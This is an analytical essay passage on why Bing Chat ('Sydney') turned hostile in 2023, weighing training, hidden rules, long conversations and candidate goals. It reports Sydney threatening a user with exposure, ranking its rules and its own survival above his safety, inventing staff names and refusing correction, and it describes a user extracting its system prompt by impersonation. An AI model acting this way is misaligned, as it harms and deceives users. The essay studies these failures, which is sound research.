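The choice of questions matters as much as the date. Someone who picks the more careful of two answers about sex education teaches the model to be careful with delicate subjects, but not necessarily how to respond when told it is wrong. The workers' questions may have covered that too, though the article's examples all concern delicate subjects.

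### Gwern Branwen's hypothesis

The best-known outside explanation of Sydney's training came from Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on language models. In February 2023 he proposed that Bing Chat ran on an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, perhaps including old chatbot datasets, with little or no RLHF. Live search results then added unpredictable material to its input.

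His argument was partly about timing, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022. He thought Microsoft could not have built its own system for RLHF, a difficult technique, in under two and a half months, and he doubted that OpenAI would share its data from years of human ratings. Supervised fine-tuning is much easier, so he thought a team with a deadline would have chosen it.

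Branwen found support in statements by Microsoft's staff. Bird had talked at length about labels and tests without mentioning reinforcement learning. Branwen was also struck by how quickly her team could get the model to produce thousands of harmful conversations, which he thought would have been hard with a model trained like ChatGPT.

Branwen's other evidence was how Sydney wrote. It fell into repetition, as models with only pretraining do, and its poems were more varied than ChatGPT's. Its mistakes also tended to grow. A model trained only by imitation mostly sees conversations that are going well. Once it writes something odd, the text no longer resembles its training examples, so its next reply is more likely to be odd too. RLHF also penalises the model's own bad answers, and Branwen thought this was why ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner when Sydney did not.

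Branwen later added to his post that he had been right and that Sydney was now confirmed to be a GPT-4 without RLHF. Microsoft did confirm in March that it was GPT-4. That had been in doubt, since an anonymous source had told Branwen it wasn't, and he had wavered himself.

There is no comparable confirmation about whether Microsoft used RLHF. Branwen took the Wall Street Journal's report as further proof that Microsoft had skipped it, but the report mentions only "more training". He also relied on a post by Parakhin from 1 March 2023, when Microsoft was introducing the three chat modes. When asked what switching modes changed, Parakhin listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" and different prompts. Branwen read this as a hint that RLHF was new. It more naturally means that the modes differed in how Microsoft had applied fine-tuning and RLHF, which leaves open whether it had used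 RLHF three weeks earlier.

When the New Yorker's account appeared, Branwen acknowledged that it contradicted his claim and that he didn't know how to reconcile the two. He suggested that Microsoft's staff had either blurred the order of events, which he thought more likely, or carried out RLHF so badly that nobody could see its effects. Either explanation could be true, but his claim remains unconfirmed as long as it depends on one of them.

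His arguments also vary in strength. His argument about time is weaker than it looks, because Microsoft had the model from the summer of 2022, as he recognised, and Bird described OpenAI as a partner in the fine-tuning. OpenAI uses "fine-tuning" for both supervised training and RLHF, so Bird's use of the word isn't evidence for one over the other. Her simulated conversations are also weak evidence. She called them potentially harmful, which doesn't mean that Bing Chat misbehaved in thousands of them, and Parakhin complained that the simulated user was too nice.

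Sydney's style is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on an executive's statements or memory. Judging by that style, Bing Chat had probably been through less RLHF than ChatGPT, or a less effective kind. The style is consistent both with no RLHF and with a short round of it on a narrow set of questions.

The dispute about RLHF matters less for the first condition than the attention it received might suggest, because supervised fine-tuning also counts as feedback, and its examples can be good or bad. If Branwen is right about the method, the first condition depends on what the sample dialogues contained.

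Branwen guessed that the old datasets included emotional and manipulative chat, and that Sydney reproduced it when a conversation turned that way. When someone else claimed that Microsoft had deliberately trained Sydney to be aggressive towards people who attacked its instructions, Branwen asked how anyone could know. The same objection applies to his own guess about the datasets.

### The hidden rules

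The system prompt is the only part of Bing Chat's preparation that outsiders have read. Liu published its rules, and Microsoft confirmed that they were genuine. They were short instructions, most of them addressed to Sydney by name. They described the model as the chat mode of Microsoft Bing search and instructed it to identify itself as "Bing Search" and not to disclose the alias Sydney. Its replies were to be positive and engaging and to avoid controversy. If users asked to see or change the rules, the model was to decline because the rules were confidential and permanent.

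None of the published rules called for threats or insults, but they did tell the model not to discuss them, so a reply that refuses to do so is following instructions. The rules also weaken one of Branwen's inferences. He took the persistence of the name Sydney as a sign that it had been in the fine-tuning dialogues. It may have been, but the rules also put the name at the top of every conversation, so the model could have used it without having learned it earlier.

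Parakhin said the leaked prompts were not genuine because the real prompt would include "few-shots", which are example conversations that show the model what developers want. Branwen thought the chatbot had made up part of the text, since some versions described abilities that Sydney could not have had. He decided that the leaks were useless as evidence.

Another user objected that he had obtained the same text many times and that it had changed when Microsoft updated Bing, as a real prompt would. He had also found an example conversation in it, with a person labelled "Human A". His account supports Parakhin's claim that the published version was missing something, and makes it less plausible that the chatbot invented all of it. Microsoft had confirmed that the rules were genuine but had not said they were complete. The published text was probably a real but incomplete copy of the prompt.

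The missing part of the prompt could matter more than the rules. Gopher, the language model that asked needless questions about sums, picked up that habit from ten example dialogues in its prompt. Example conversations in Bing Chat's prompt could have had a similar influence, however it was fine-tuned. Examples of the chatbot standing its ground against a mistaken user would have demonstrated the manner Parakhin later described, while examples only about hotels and televisions would have given it no guidance on handling an argument with a user.

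Microsoft rewrote Sydney's instructions after the February conversations to stop its arguments with users. The new instructions told Sydney to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user, and to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. Microsoft could make this change within days, far faster than it could retrain the model. The change doesn't show whether the old instructions had caused the arguments.

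### Whether the feedback was correct

If the example dialogues contained quarrels, or raters preferred slightly edgy replies, then the feedback was misspecified and Sydney was doing roughly what it had been trained to do. Parakhin's interview is the best evidence for this, and Branwen's guess about old datasets, if correct, would lead to the same result. But this may explain only part of the behaviour, since nobody has suggested that Microsoft's examples included blackmail or a declaration of love to a married man. If training encouraged a little edginess and the model carried it much further in conversations unlike any it had seen, the case would involve both misspecified feedback and goal misgeneralization. It would then resemble the experiment in which models rewarded for flattery went on to tampering that nobody had rewarded.

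If instead the dialogues were polite but narrow, goal misgeneralization remains possible. The model would have seen many examples of helpful answers to cooperative users and few, if any, of responses to accusations. Several different goals could have produced the same good replies in training and led to different replies only when a user pushed back. Bird's description of the tests, Parakhin's surprise and the New Yorker's examples all fit this account but don't establish it, because they mostly concern what Microsoft tested and worried about, which may differ from what it trained on. As with InstructGPT's shoplifting advice, the raters' choices would be far better evidence.

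Bing Chat may also have had very little fine-tuning on how to behave towards people. In that case, its hostile replies came from what it had learned in pretraining, and there may have been no trained goal to misgeneralize. OpenAI's warning and Branwen's observations about style make this a serious possibility.

However, Microsoft very likely did at least some fine-tuning. Bird spoke of it at the launch, and Parakhin wrote that the model had to understand the internal syntax of Bing's search system. In ordinary use, Bing Chat searched, summarised and cited its sources. It learned to do this from either fine-tuning or the prompt, and either could also have led it to learn an unintended version of the task.

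The first condition probably holds for the threats and false accusations, since no source suggests that Microsoft rewarded or demonstrated them. It is much more doubtful for Sydney's argumentative, slightly provocative refusals to concede a point, because one of the people responsible has since said that this manner was partly intended. Goal misgeneralization is therefore a more plausible explanation of the blackmail threat to Lazar than of the argument about what year it was, provided that Microsoft had trained the model's conduct enough for it to have learned a goal.

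## Provocation and long conversations as explanations

To count as goal misgeneralization, Sydney's behaviour must have appeared in conditions that were rare or absent in training. Microsoft blamed long conversations and the tone of users' questions, which may be the kind of new conditions in which an unintended goal affects behaviour. But users might also have confused or goaded the model into behaving this way without it having a goal of its own. Which explanation fits better depends on what the model did in those conversations and on whether Microsoft described them correctly.

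### Microsoft's explanation and the cap

On 15 February 2023 Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing Chat could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. It suggested that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes tried to match the tone of the user's questions, which could lead to a style Microsoft hadn't intended. The company added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people wouldn't run into it.

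Provocation and long conversations are both plausible causes for a model that continues the text of a conversation. In human writing, an angry message often gets an angry answer, and after 15 questions the text contained many earlier questions and answers as well as the latest message.

Two days later Microsoft introduced its cap of five turns per session, citing only the first cause. After the fifth turn, Bing Chat prompted the user to start a new topic, and the system cleared the old conversation so that it could not confuse the model. The cap also gave quarrels less time to develop. Five turns is only a third of the length at which Microsoft had found problems, so the company either wanted a wide safety margin or knew of problems in shorter conversations.

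Microsoft's cap on conversation length was a sensible precaution, but it is a poor test of whether long conversations caused the hostility, because Microsoft made other changes at about the same time. Willison (2023) noted in *Bing* that by 17 February the chatbot was answering questions about itself with a stock refusal. Microsoft also rewrote the chatbot's hidden instructions. Any of these changes could have reduced the hostility.

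Microsoft's later decision to allow 30 turns, twice the length it had warned about, doesn't settle the matter either. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Mikhail Parakhin, the Bing executive, writing in September 2023 that nobody reached 30 and that the limit by then mostly served to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation.

### How long the hostile conversations were

The published conversations went wrong at very different points. The counts below come from the exchanges that Willison reproduced and from *RealHarm*, Lejeune, Liu and colleagues' collection of publicly reported chatbot failures. Willison gives only highlights of the argument about the film *Avatar*, and *RealHarm* has only parts of Kevin Roose's conversation, so the counts for those two are minimums.

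| Conversation | User's message that drew the behaviour | What the user had just done |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin von Hagen's question about the rules | Apparently the 1st | Asked whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him |
| The exchange about memory | 3rd | Pointed out that a conversation it claimed to recall was blank |
| The Associated Press interview | After a handful | Asked about its past mistakes |
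| The argument about *Avatar* | 8th or later | Insisted that it was wrong about the year |
| Roose's conversation (declaration of love) | 25th or later | Agreed to hear a secret |
| The complaint from India, November 2022 | Unknown | Compared it to a robot |

Of these, only Roose's conversation had clearly passed 15 questions when the behaviour appeared. In the *Avatar* exchange, the user sent at least 12 messages, and the chatbot first openly rebuked the user in reply to the eighth message that Willison shows. A five-turn cap would have ended that conversation before the insults, but after the chatbot got the year wrong.

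The exchange about memory lasted exactly five turns, so the cap would not have shortened it. A user asked whether Bing Chat remembered their last session. It replied that it stored all its conversations, then displayed an empty box. When the user pointed this out, it produced a string of nearly identical sentences about having lost its memories. Microsoft associated this repetitiveness with 15 or more questions, but here it appeared in the third reply.

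Von Hagen's case is the hardest to attribute to conversation length. The chatbot began its reply to him by introducing itself as Bing, which its hidden rules told it to do only at the start of a conversation, so this was probably its first message, with no long history to confuse it. It had searched for his name and found his post about those rules. It called him curious and intelligent, but also a potential threat, and wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him. It warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

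These cases show that the behaviour didn't require a long conversation, but they don't rule out an effect of length, since the published conversations aren't a random sample. Even if length had no effect of its own, a 30-turn conversation would offer six times as many opportunities for a bad reply as a five-turn one.

Willison suggested that in long conversations the original rules might have scrolled out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The model would then have been replying without its instructions. This can't explain a hostile first reply. It also fits poorly with Roose's conversation, where the chatbot, while declaring its love, described its duties in phrases that match the published rules almost word for word. Either the rules were still in its input, or it had picked up the phrases from earlier replies or from training.

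### Whether the chatbot copied its users

Some people outside Microsoft also thought Sydney reflected its users. The writer Dan Sinker, quoted in Willison (2023), compared a long conversation with such a chatbot to a hall of mirrors. If the user gets testy, he said, so does the chatbot, and if the user makes a strange request, such as asking it to imagine what it might do if it weren't a bot, the answer will be strange too. He argued that users end up talking to themselves because the chatbot can remember only the recent conversation.

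The argument about *Avatar* is a good test of this because it began with a request for showtimes. On 12 February 2023, a Reddit user asked where the film was showing that day, and Bing Chat took this to mean the 2009 film. When the user specified *Avatar: The Way of Water*, it replied that the film had not come out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. The user then asked for the date, and Bing Chat correctly answered 12 February 2023.

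The user then asked whether 2022 could be in the future if the year was 2023. Bing Chat agreed that it could not, but it then changed the date instead of correcting what it had written about the film. It said that today was 12 February 2022 and that the user would have to wait about ten months. When the user reported that their phone showed 2023, it suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. It complained that the user was wasting its time and called them unreasonable and stubborn. Finally, it gave them three options: admit the error and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". The interface displayed buttons for the first two.

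The user had been persistent but never rude. They asked why the chatbot sounded aggressive, assured it of their good intentions, and asked how they could help it believe them. Bing Chat copied some of their wording, repeating "trust me on this one" to assert the opposite claim, but the insults were its own. Roose also stayed friendly and twice asked to change the subject, but the chatbot kept returning to love. Another user just gave it a link to Willison's post and mentioned that, according to the post, it had thought the year was 2022. It replied that Willison had invented the conversation.

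Sinker's mirror explanation may still be partly right, because the chatbot could also copy itself. Its replies to the *Avatar* user were far longer than the user's messages, so its own words made up most of the text it was continuing. In three successive replies it wrote that it had been "a good Bing", with much of the same wording around the phrase. Copying its own text could explain how a mild disagreement grew into an ultimatum, but not why the model responded to a polite correction by changing the date it gave.

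Disagreement doesn't lead every model to defend a false claim the way Bing Chat did. In a ChatGPT exchange that Lejeune and colleagues include, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, receives the right answer, and suggests that it might be 3. ChatGPT apologises and agrees. Two conversations can't establish how either model usually behaved, but they show that the user's objection alone doesn't determine the response. The model's training and instructions also matter.

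### Triggering a tendency or creating one

Commenters on Hubinger's post, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, debated how much of the hostility came from users. One commenter usually dismissed such failures because they tended to involve a person trying hard to make the AI misbehave, and no other tool has to withstand that much misuse, but found Bing Chat more worrying because it seemed to misbehave by accident.

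Another commenter agreed that many users had been provoking Bing Chat, but thought they were triggering something already there. The commenter said its hostile reactions had a particular, consistent style, which suggested that they came mostly from the model, and perhaps its system prompt. In the commenter's view, the same messages would not have produced anything similar in ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Users basically had to ask those two to play an evil character to make them act maliciously. The commenter's examples of provoking Bing Chat were much milder, such as calling it "kiddo" and suggesting that something was wrong with its behaviour. The user who had called it "kiddo" explained that they had meant it kindly.

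Another commenter thought that many humans would also become defensive in most of these situations. People often phrase things this way when they want to upset someone without being openly aggressive. On this view, Bing Chat was misaligned with what its developers wanted, but not obviously worse than an ordinary, insecure person.

The comparison with humans is fair for some of the conversations, and it suggests where the model could have learned to write like this. It is also compatible with the claim that the model had a stable tendency, since other people can trigger a person's insecurity without creating it. Microsoft had set out to make a search assistant, so it wouldn't have intended such a tendency.

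The comparison also fits some cases badly. One user, who had talked with Bing Chat only about four times, reported that it became suspicious when asked an innocent question about ASCII art, pictures made from typed characters. Another, who had used it for about a week, mostly for searches and friendly conversations, reported only one defensive exchange. These reports are anecdotal, but they fit a tendency that ordinary searches rarely triggered. Marcus Hutchins's result is better evidence because he used a different film and still recreated the argument about the year.

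The word "provocation" can blur the difference between asking for hostile text and triggering it without asking. The user's request accounts for most of the content when a reporter asks for scandalous gossip and the chatbot invents some, but not when someone asks for film times and eventually receives a demand for an apology. In the second case, the user's objections explain when the chatbot became hostile, but something in the model or its instructions has to explain why.

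### The complaint from November 2022

By mid-February 2023 many users had read about Sydney and wanted to see it for themselves, and Bing's search results could feed articles about its outbursts back into the model. Publicity might therefore have produced some of the later cases. It can't have produced the case from India, which a user reported on a Microsoft forum on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than two months before Microsoft launched Bing Chat.

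Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that a user said Sydney had become rude after they compared it to a robot named Sophia. When the user warned that they might report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen to, believe or help them. When they threatened to share screenshots, it called them delusional or paranoid. Willison (2023) quotes another reply, in which Sydney wrote that it was "perfect and superior" and did not want the user's feedback.

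Provocation played some part here. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that the user became more aggressive as their frustration grew, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it. But if the user's account is right, the chatbot's rudeness began with a comparison to a robot, so the swearing may have made an existing quarrel worse.

The complaint is weak evidence for other reasons too. Fortune couldn't confirm that the replies were genuine, although they resembled those from February and Gary Marcus, a writer on AI, concluded that the exchange was not a hoax. It is also unclear which model produced them, since Microsoft tested both older models and GPT-4 in India. Parts of the exchange barely make sense, including a running story about a battle between Sydney's creator and Sophia. Those parts look more like a model losing track of the conversation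 than one competently pursuing a goal.

The complaint also gave Microsoft a chance to learn about the problem. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that another forum user wanted the bot removed or completely fixed, while the customer service representative didn't seem to understand the complaint. Parakhin had claimed that there was no negative feedback of this type, but he later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. If the team had overlooked these quarrels, it is unlikely to have turned them into examples of how the chatbot should handle an argument.

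### What later research says about long conversations

Later experiments support Microsoft's claim that long sessions confuse a model. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated conversations with 15 language models on six kinds of text-generation task. They compared the models' performance when a single message specified the whole task with their performance when the details emerged over several turns. Every leading model they tested did significantly worse over several turns, by 39% on average according to the abstract (a figure in the paper gives 35%). The models' reliability fell much more than their aptitude did, and models that made a mistake tended not to recover.

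This resembles the argument about *Avatar*, where the mistake was the claim that the film had not come out. It also suggests that the problem comes from an early mistake that stays in the text, rather than from reaching a fifteenth question.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause of the drop in performance. They argue that the models keep their abilities but misjudge what the user wants, and that the failure lies in the interaction between user and model. In their experiments, a method based on this idea significantly reduced the drop across a variety of models.

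Their result is relevant to whether Bing Chat kept its abilities. If a small adjustment can restore most of a model's performance in long conversations, the model can get lost in one and still have the capability in Shah and colleagues' sense.

These findings probably apply broadly to a model from early 2023. The drop appeared in several developers' models, all newer than Bing Chat's, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training. But the experiments measured task performance rather than persona drift, the gradual departure from a chatbot's intended character, and the simulated users weren't trying to provoke the models. The results make it likely that Bing Chat became less reliable as conversations went on, but they don't show that an unreliable model should become hostile.

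### Length and provocation as a distribution shift

Microsoft's explanation describes when Bing Chat was most likely to misbehave, and goal misgeneralization could explain why, so both can be true. In Monster Gridworld, for example, the agents collected useless shields only in long games, but they did so because of a preference they had learned in short ones.

Long or heated conversations were probably a distribution shift for Bing Chat. In its 15 February post, Microsoft admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using chat for "social entertainment", and mentioned two-hour sessions. Parakhin described the simulated user in his team's tests as very nice. The chatbot seems to have behaved well in more ordinary use. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* reports that it had produced workout routines and travel itineraries without problems.

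The second condition would still fail if the training conversations had included many arguments with users. Quarrels in the pretraining text don't count, because a model can be trained on thousands of them and still have no examples of how a search assistant should respond when a user tells it that it is wrong. Most users probably never saw the behaviour, but that doesn't matter because the definition concerns how the system behaves in the new setting, which here is a disagreement with a user.

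If long conversations and provocation had made the chatbot incoherent, that would be a capability failure, not goal misgeneralization. The exchange about memory looks like a capability failure, because the chatbot claimed an ability it didn't have, produced an empty box and then repeated itself. The complaint from India includes both coherent replies to the user's threats and a story that made little sense.

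They would also exclude it if the chatbot had merely copied its users' tone, since a model can pick up that habit in pretraining without learning any goal from its later training. Matching the user's tone could itself be called an unintended goal, because with polite users it leads to the same replies as being polite. That goal would have produced different conversations with the *Avatar* user and Roose, who were both friendly.

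Bing Chat replied to von Hagen coherently and without copying his tone. It searched for him, identified him, connected him with the published rules and answered his question. That question invited it to weigh its rules against his safety, but he hadn't asked for a threat.

The *Avatar* exchange is less clear, because it started with a factual mistake that a competent search assistant should not make. But Bing Chat had given the right date moments earlier and could follow the user's reasoning about it. It answered each objection and still produced the suggested replies that its hidden rules required after every message, including an apology for the user to send. Contrary to Microsoft's account of confusion, it seems to have kept track of which question it was answering and used the abilities it still had to defend the wrong answer.

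## What goal could the behaviour have served?

In the argument about *Avatar*, Bing Chat seems to have used its remaining abilities to defend a wrong answer. This would be goal misgeneralization only if it could also have given a helpful answer, and if the defence served an identifiable goal that had fitted its training. Plausible goals are protecting its rules, winning arguments, keeping the user's attention or affection, and continuing in the conversation's existing tone. The best evidence for deciding among them comes from the conversations with Marvin von Hagen and Kevin Roose, where Bing Chat's famous lines read rather differently alongside the messages that led to them.

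### Von Hagen's questions about himself

Von Hagen had got Bing Chat to print its rules by claiming to be an OpenAI developer and asking for "the full Sydney document", and he posted them on Twitter. According to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023), five days later, after joking with friends about what AI systems probably thought of each of them, he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. He must have asked more than once, because the hostile lines in his best-known tweet, which the AI Incident Database preserves, come from at least three different replies.

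The reply Time quotes is fairly mild. Bing Chat called von Hagen talented and adventurous but also a potential threat to its confidentiality, and wrote that it didn't want to harm him or be harmed by him.

Bing Chat's statement that its rules were more important than not harming von Hagen comes from the exchange that Willison reproduces. Von Hagen's question had included both options, and Bing Chat picked one and used his wording.

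In the rest of that reply, Bing Chat wrote that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first or asked for harmful content. "In that case", it continued, it would perform the task with a disclaimer, summarise the search results in a harmless way, or do a similar but harmless task. Taken literally, it was threatening to follow the steps that its hidden rules prescribed for harmful requests. It then mentioned its rules on politicians and copyright, which he hadn't asked about. Only the closing warning about the authorities reads like a real threat.

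In the version Futurism reported, Bing Chat told von Hagen to stop hacking it and respect its boundaries. He asked whether his survival mattered more than its own. It answered that its own mattered more, because it had a duty to serve Bing Chat's users.

Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* reports a longer exchange in which the threats developed over several replies. Bing Chat first accused von Hagen and Kevin Liu of seriously violating its trust. Von Hagen asked whether it knew that he might be able to shut it down. It replied that it doubted he could, described its layers of protection, and warned him of legal consequences. When he told it that it was bluffing and couldn't do anything to him, it denied bluffing and wrote that it could report his location, publish his personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job or a degree. Each reply answered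 his latest challenge, and the most specific threat came only after he had dared it to act.

### Two hours with Kevin Roose

The transcript that Roose (2023) published with his column, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, shows that the chatbot came to declare its love more gradually than the column suggests. Roose wrote in the column that the declaration came "out of nowhere".

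He began by asking Bing Chat about its rules. It refused to give its code name, but when he asked whether it was Sydney, it replied, "How did you know that?" It said it felt good about its rules and listed the topics they covered, but it wouldn't show him the rules themselves.

Roose then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the personality that people repress. Bing Chat looked up the term and replied that it doubted it had one. Roose suggested wishes such a self might have, including a change to its rules, and asked Bing Chat to be as unfiltered as possible. It responded with the well-known passage about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, powerful and alive, but introduced this as an experiment that did not show "the real me". The roundup *AI #1* calls the passage a very good response to Roose's request, which seems fair.

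When Roose asked what destructive acts the shadow self might enjoy, the safety system deleted Bing Chat's answer. He asked again, as a hypothetical, and Bing Chat listed acts that included hacking and manipulating users. The safety system deleted that answer too. Bing Chat then wrote that it wanted to change the subject, and Roose urged it, "as a friend", to keep going. It replied that he was pushy and manipulative and told him to go away. When he apologised, it immediately replied that it forgave him and agreed to be friends.

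Roose then asked Bing Chat about the people who had built it. It invented three, Alice, Bob and Carol, and when he asked for surnames it added Smith, Jones and Lee. When he couldn't find them on the companies' websites, it said they used false names with it. Roose said this was unfair, and it agreed.

A few replies later, Bing Chat asked whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it. He wrote that he trusted and liked it. It called him one of its favourite users and offered to tell him a secret. He asked for one it had never told anyone, and it replied that it was Sydney and was in love with him.

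From then on, Sydney ended 15 of its 18 replies with the same three questions about belief, trust and liking. Roose tried several other subjects. When he asked about its new role in a search engine, it wrote that it hated the role and cared only about him. When he suggested films, it chose romantic ones to watch with him. When he asked which programming languages it knew, it named Python, C++ and Java, then wrote with regret that it didn't know the language of love. When he mentioned a lovely Valentine's Day dinner with his wife, it told him that the dinner had been boring.

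Finally Roose asked it to switch back into search mode and help him buy a rake. Bing Chat searched the web and gave him five things to consider, without mentioning love. He thanked it, and it asked (with a heart-eyed emoji) whether he wanted to talk about something else. He replied that he didn't, but had the feeling that it did. Bing Chat had dropped the subject of love for two replies and returned to it only after this hint, although Roose's column described its behaviour as a quest that it wouldn't drop.

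### Whether Bing Chat could still help

Shah and colleagues define a model as capable of a task if people can quickly tune it to do the task well. Microsoft changed Bing Chat's behaviour quickly. By 17 February, a spokesperson had told Fortune (2023) that the company had updated the service several times in response to feedback, and Willison wrote that day that Sydney had been reined in.

However, the cap on conversations and the stock refusals stop a quarrel without doing what the user asked for. Someone who wants to know where a film is showing still has no answer if the chatbot politely ends the conversation. The speed of the changes therefore shows that the hostile replies were easy to suppress, but it is little evidence of whether Bing Chat could have handled the disagreement well. Karnofsky, who expected its behaviour to be easy to change, warned that such changes might give false reassurance.

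The request for a rake is better evidence, because one sentence from Roose was enough to bring back the intended behaviour. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had noticed something similar. In a passage that *AI #1* quotes, he says that search results set back anyone trying to keep Sydney talking. The chatbot seemed to give most weight to its latest answer, so it was much more likely to return to its ordinary manner after a search result.

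Shopping for a rake doesn't involve a disagreement, so we also need to ask what solving the *Avatar* user's problem required. The published rules for Bing Chat stated that its internal knowledge ended in 2021, which may explain why it first treated a film from December 2022 as a future release. But once it had found the current date, it had everything it needed to correct its answer.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a method by Everitt and colleagues that could test this. Researchers first measure a system's abilities in controlled settings, then calculate the best behaviour those abilities allow, and then measure how far the system falls short of it. They could have tested separately whether Bing Chat could read a date, compare two dates and correct an earlier statement. If it had passed all three tests, a lack of ability would not have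 explained its failure in the argument.

Even without such a test, the third condition very probably holds for Roose's conversation and for von Hagen's, since Bing Chat could have described a student without threatening him. It probably holds for the *Avatar* argument too, but this is less certain.

### Protecting the rules

Bing Chat's hidden rules included an instruction to keep them confidential, so a goal of protecting them would have an obvious source. A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested how that goal could have spread. Their best guess was that fine-tuning had taught the model to resist manipulation, such as prompt injections and false corrections, and that it then resisted honest corrections too, which they described as goal misgeneralization. If everyone who challenged the model in training was trying to trick it, resisting manipulation would have led to the same replies as resisting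 any challenge. But nobody outside the companies knows whether Microsoft used this kind of training.

Von Hagen's conversations support this candidate, since Bing Chat repeatedly brought up the theft of its rules. It also named him and Liu when a reporter for Tom's Hardware, who had not taken its rules, asked who had harmed it.

But a system that was guarding its secrets should not have given them away so readily. Its disclosure to the supposed OpenAI developer is the weaker example, because a system deceived about who is asking may still be trying to keep its secrets. Roose, however, only invited it to share a secret, without tricking it, and it chose to tell him its code name, Sydney, which its rules told it not to disclose. And in the same reply in which it told von Hagen that its rules were more important than not harming him, it claimed that it could not reveal them to anyone and then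 paraphrased several of them.

By then von Hagen had also published the rules, so no threat could make them secret again, though one might still have deterred him from a second attempt. Narrowing the candidate goal to "be hostile to people who have attacked you" could make it fit the behaviour, but the narrower goal does little more than restate that behaviour, so it doesn't meet the requirement that the goal be non-trivial.

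### Winning the argument

A goal of winning arguments could also have been consistent with Sydney's training. If the assistant was always right in the example conversations, "stick to your answer" would have produced the same replies as "stick to your answer when it is correct". The published rules also required Sydney's reasoning to be "rigorous, intelligent and defensible". A model could follow that instruction by reasoning well or by defending whatever it had already written.

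The *Avatar* argument is the strongest case for this goal. After Bing Chat switched to claiming that the year was 2022, it did not back down in any of the eight later replies that Willison reproduces. In a similar case that *AI #1* retells, the chatbot claimed to remember its favourite user, Adam, and produced summaries of conversations from the previous Halloween and Christmas, before he could have had access. When he objected, it asked him to prove that he knew what he himself had written. Similarly, when Roose promised that he wasn't in love with it, the chatbot insisted that he was.

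However, Bing Chat often conceded. It agreed immediately that the box with the supposed memory was empty, it changed its story about Alice, Bob and Carol when Roose questioned their names, and it apologised to him after their quarrel. Anyone proposing this goal has to explain why it applied to the argument about the year but not to these cases.

A detail of the *Avatar* argument also counts against the idea that Bing Chat was seeking agreement. The user, probably because of a typo, offered to give reasons to believe that it *was* 2022, which was Bing Chat's own position. A system seeking agreement should have accepted, but Bing Chat refused to listen and called the user wrong, confused and rude. It may have understood what the user meant to write. Even so, the reply better fits a system that was continuing an argument than one that was trying to win it.

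"Never withdraw a disputed claim" is a better description than "get the user to admit that you are right", because Bing Chat did the first very well in some conversations, but none of these users came to agree with it.

### Keeping the user's attention

The rules called for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and Willison suggested that this line alone might explain Bing Chat's fascinating weirdness. After every reply, the model also had to suggest what the user might write next. With a cooperative user, being helpful and keeping the conversation going lead to similar replies, so training might not have distinguished between the two goals. Parakhin's remark that a chatbot with some edge draws people in suggests that his team valued engagement for its own sake. If so, keeping people's attention would have been partly an intended goal.

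The last hour of Roose's conversation with Bing Chat is the main support for the idea that its goal could have been to win the user's affection. Bing Chat praised him, told him he was unique, asked repeatedly whether he liked it, and disparaged his marriage. A person who did all this would seem to want his affection.

But before the declaration of love, Bing Chat told Roose to go away and leave it alone. It also threatened to end the conversation with the *Avatar* user. These are strange things for a system trying to keep someone talking to write. In the last hour, it persisted after Roose said he was uncomfortable, which would usually drive a person away. He stayed, but he was a journalist who wanted to see what it would do, so the length of the conversation doesn't show that its replies were well chosen to keep him.

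### Continuing in the same tone

The fourth candidate goal is to continue in the tone of the whole conversation, including Bing Chat's own replies. This is a variant of Microsoft's explanation that the model matched its users' tone. Microsoft's version doesn't fit the conversations with the friendly *Avatar* user or Roose.

A goal of staying in the established tone could easily have fitted training. If the example conversations began politely and stayed polite, that goal would have led to the same replies as a goal of staying polite. The replies would have differed only in a conversation that had turned sour or romantic.

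This candidate also explains much that is hard to explain with the others. Bing Chat asked Roose to leave during a quarrel and begged for his love during a romance, and each request fitted what had just come before. It kept repeating its three questions about belief, trust and liking because they were already in the text. When Roose brought up a rake, it gave several paragraphs of shopping advice and stopped declaring its love until he alluded to it. Even its refusal to hear reasons in the dispute over whether the year was 2022 makes sense as another line in an argument.

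Matching the tone of the conversation also has problems as a candidate goal. Bing Chat's first message to von Hagen had no earlier replies to match, although his question was confrontational and the search results described an attack. Roose's apology turned an angry exchange friendly in one reply, but the *Avatar* user's assurance of good intentions changed nothing. Explaining both cases would require a rule for when the user's tone outweighs the chatbot's, and each exception added to that rule would weaken the explanation.

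This also may not be a goal at all. Pretraining roughly teaches a model to continue text in a fitting way, and Shah and colleagues would require only that the behaviour amount to doing some non-trivial task well. They accept "follow your partner" as the misgeneralized goal of the agent that visited coloured spheres, and "follow the tone" isn't obviously simpler. Under Langosco and colleagues' narrower definition, it probably isn't a goal, because it looks much more like a fixed rule than the pursuit of an outcome.

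I think continuing in the same tone is the best-supported candidate, followed by refusing to withdraw disputed claims. Affection and secrecy have much less support than either.

### Whether a threat reveals an aim

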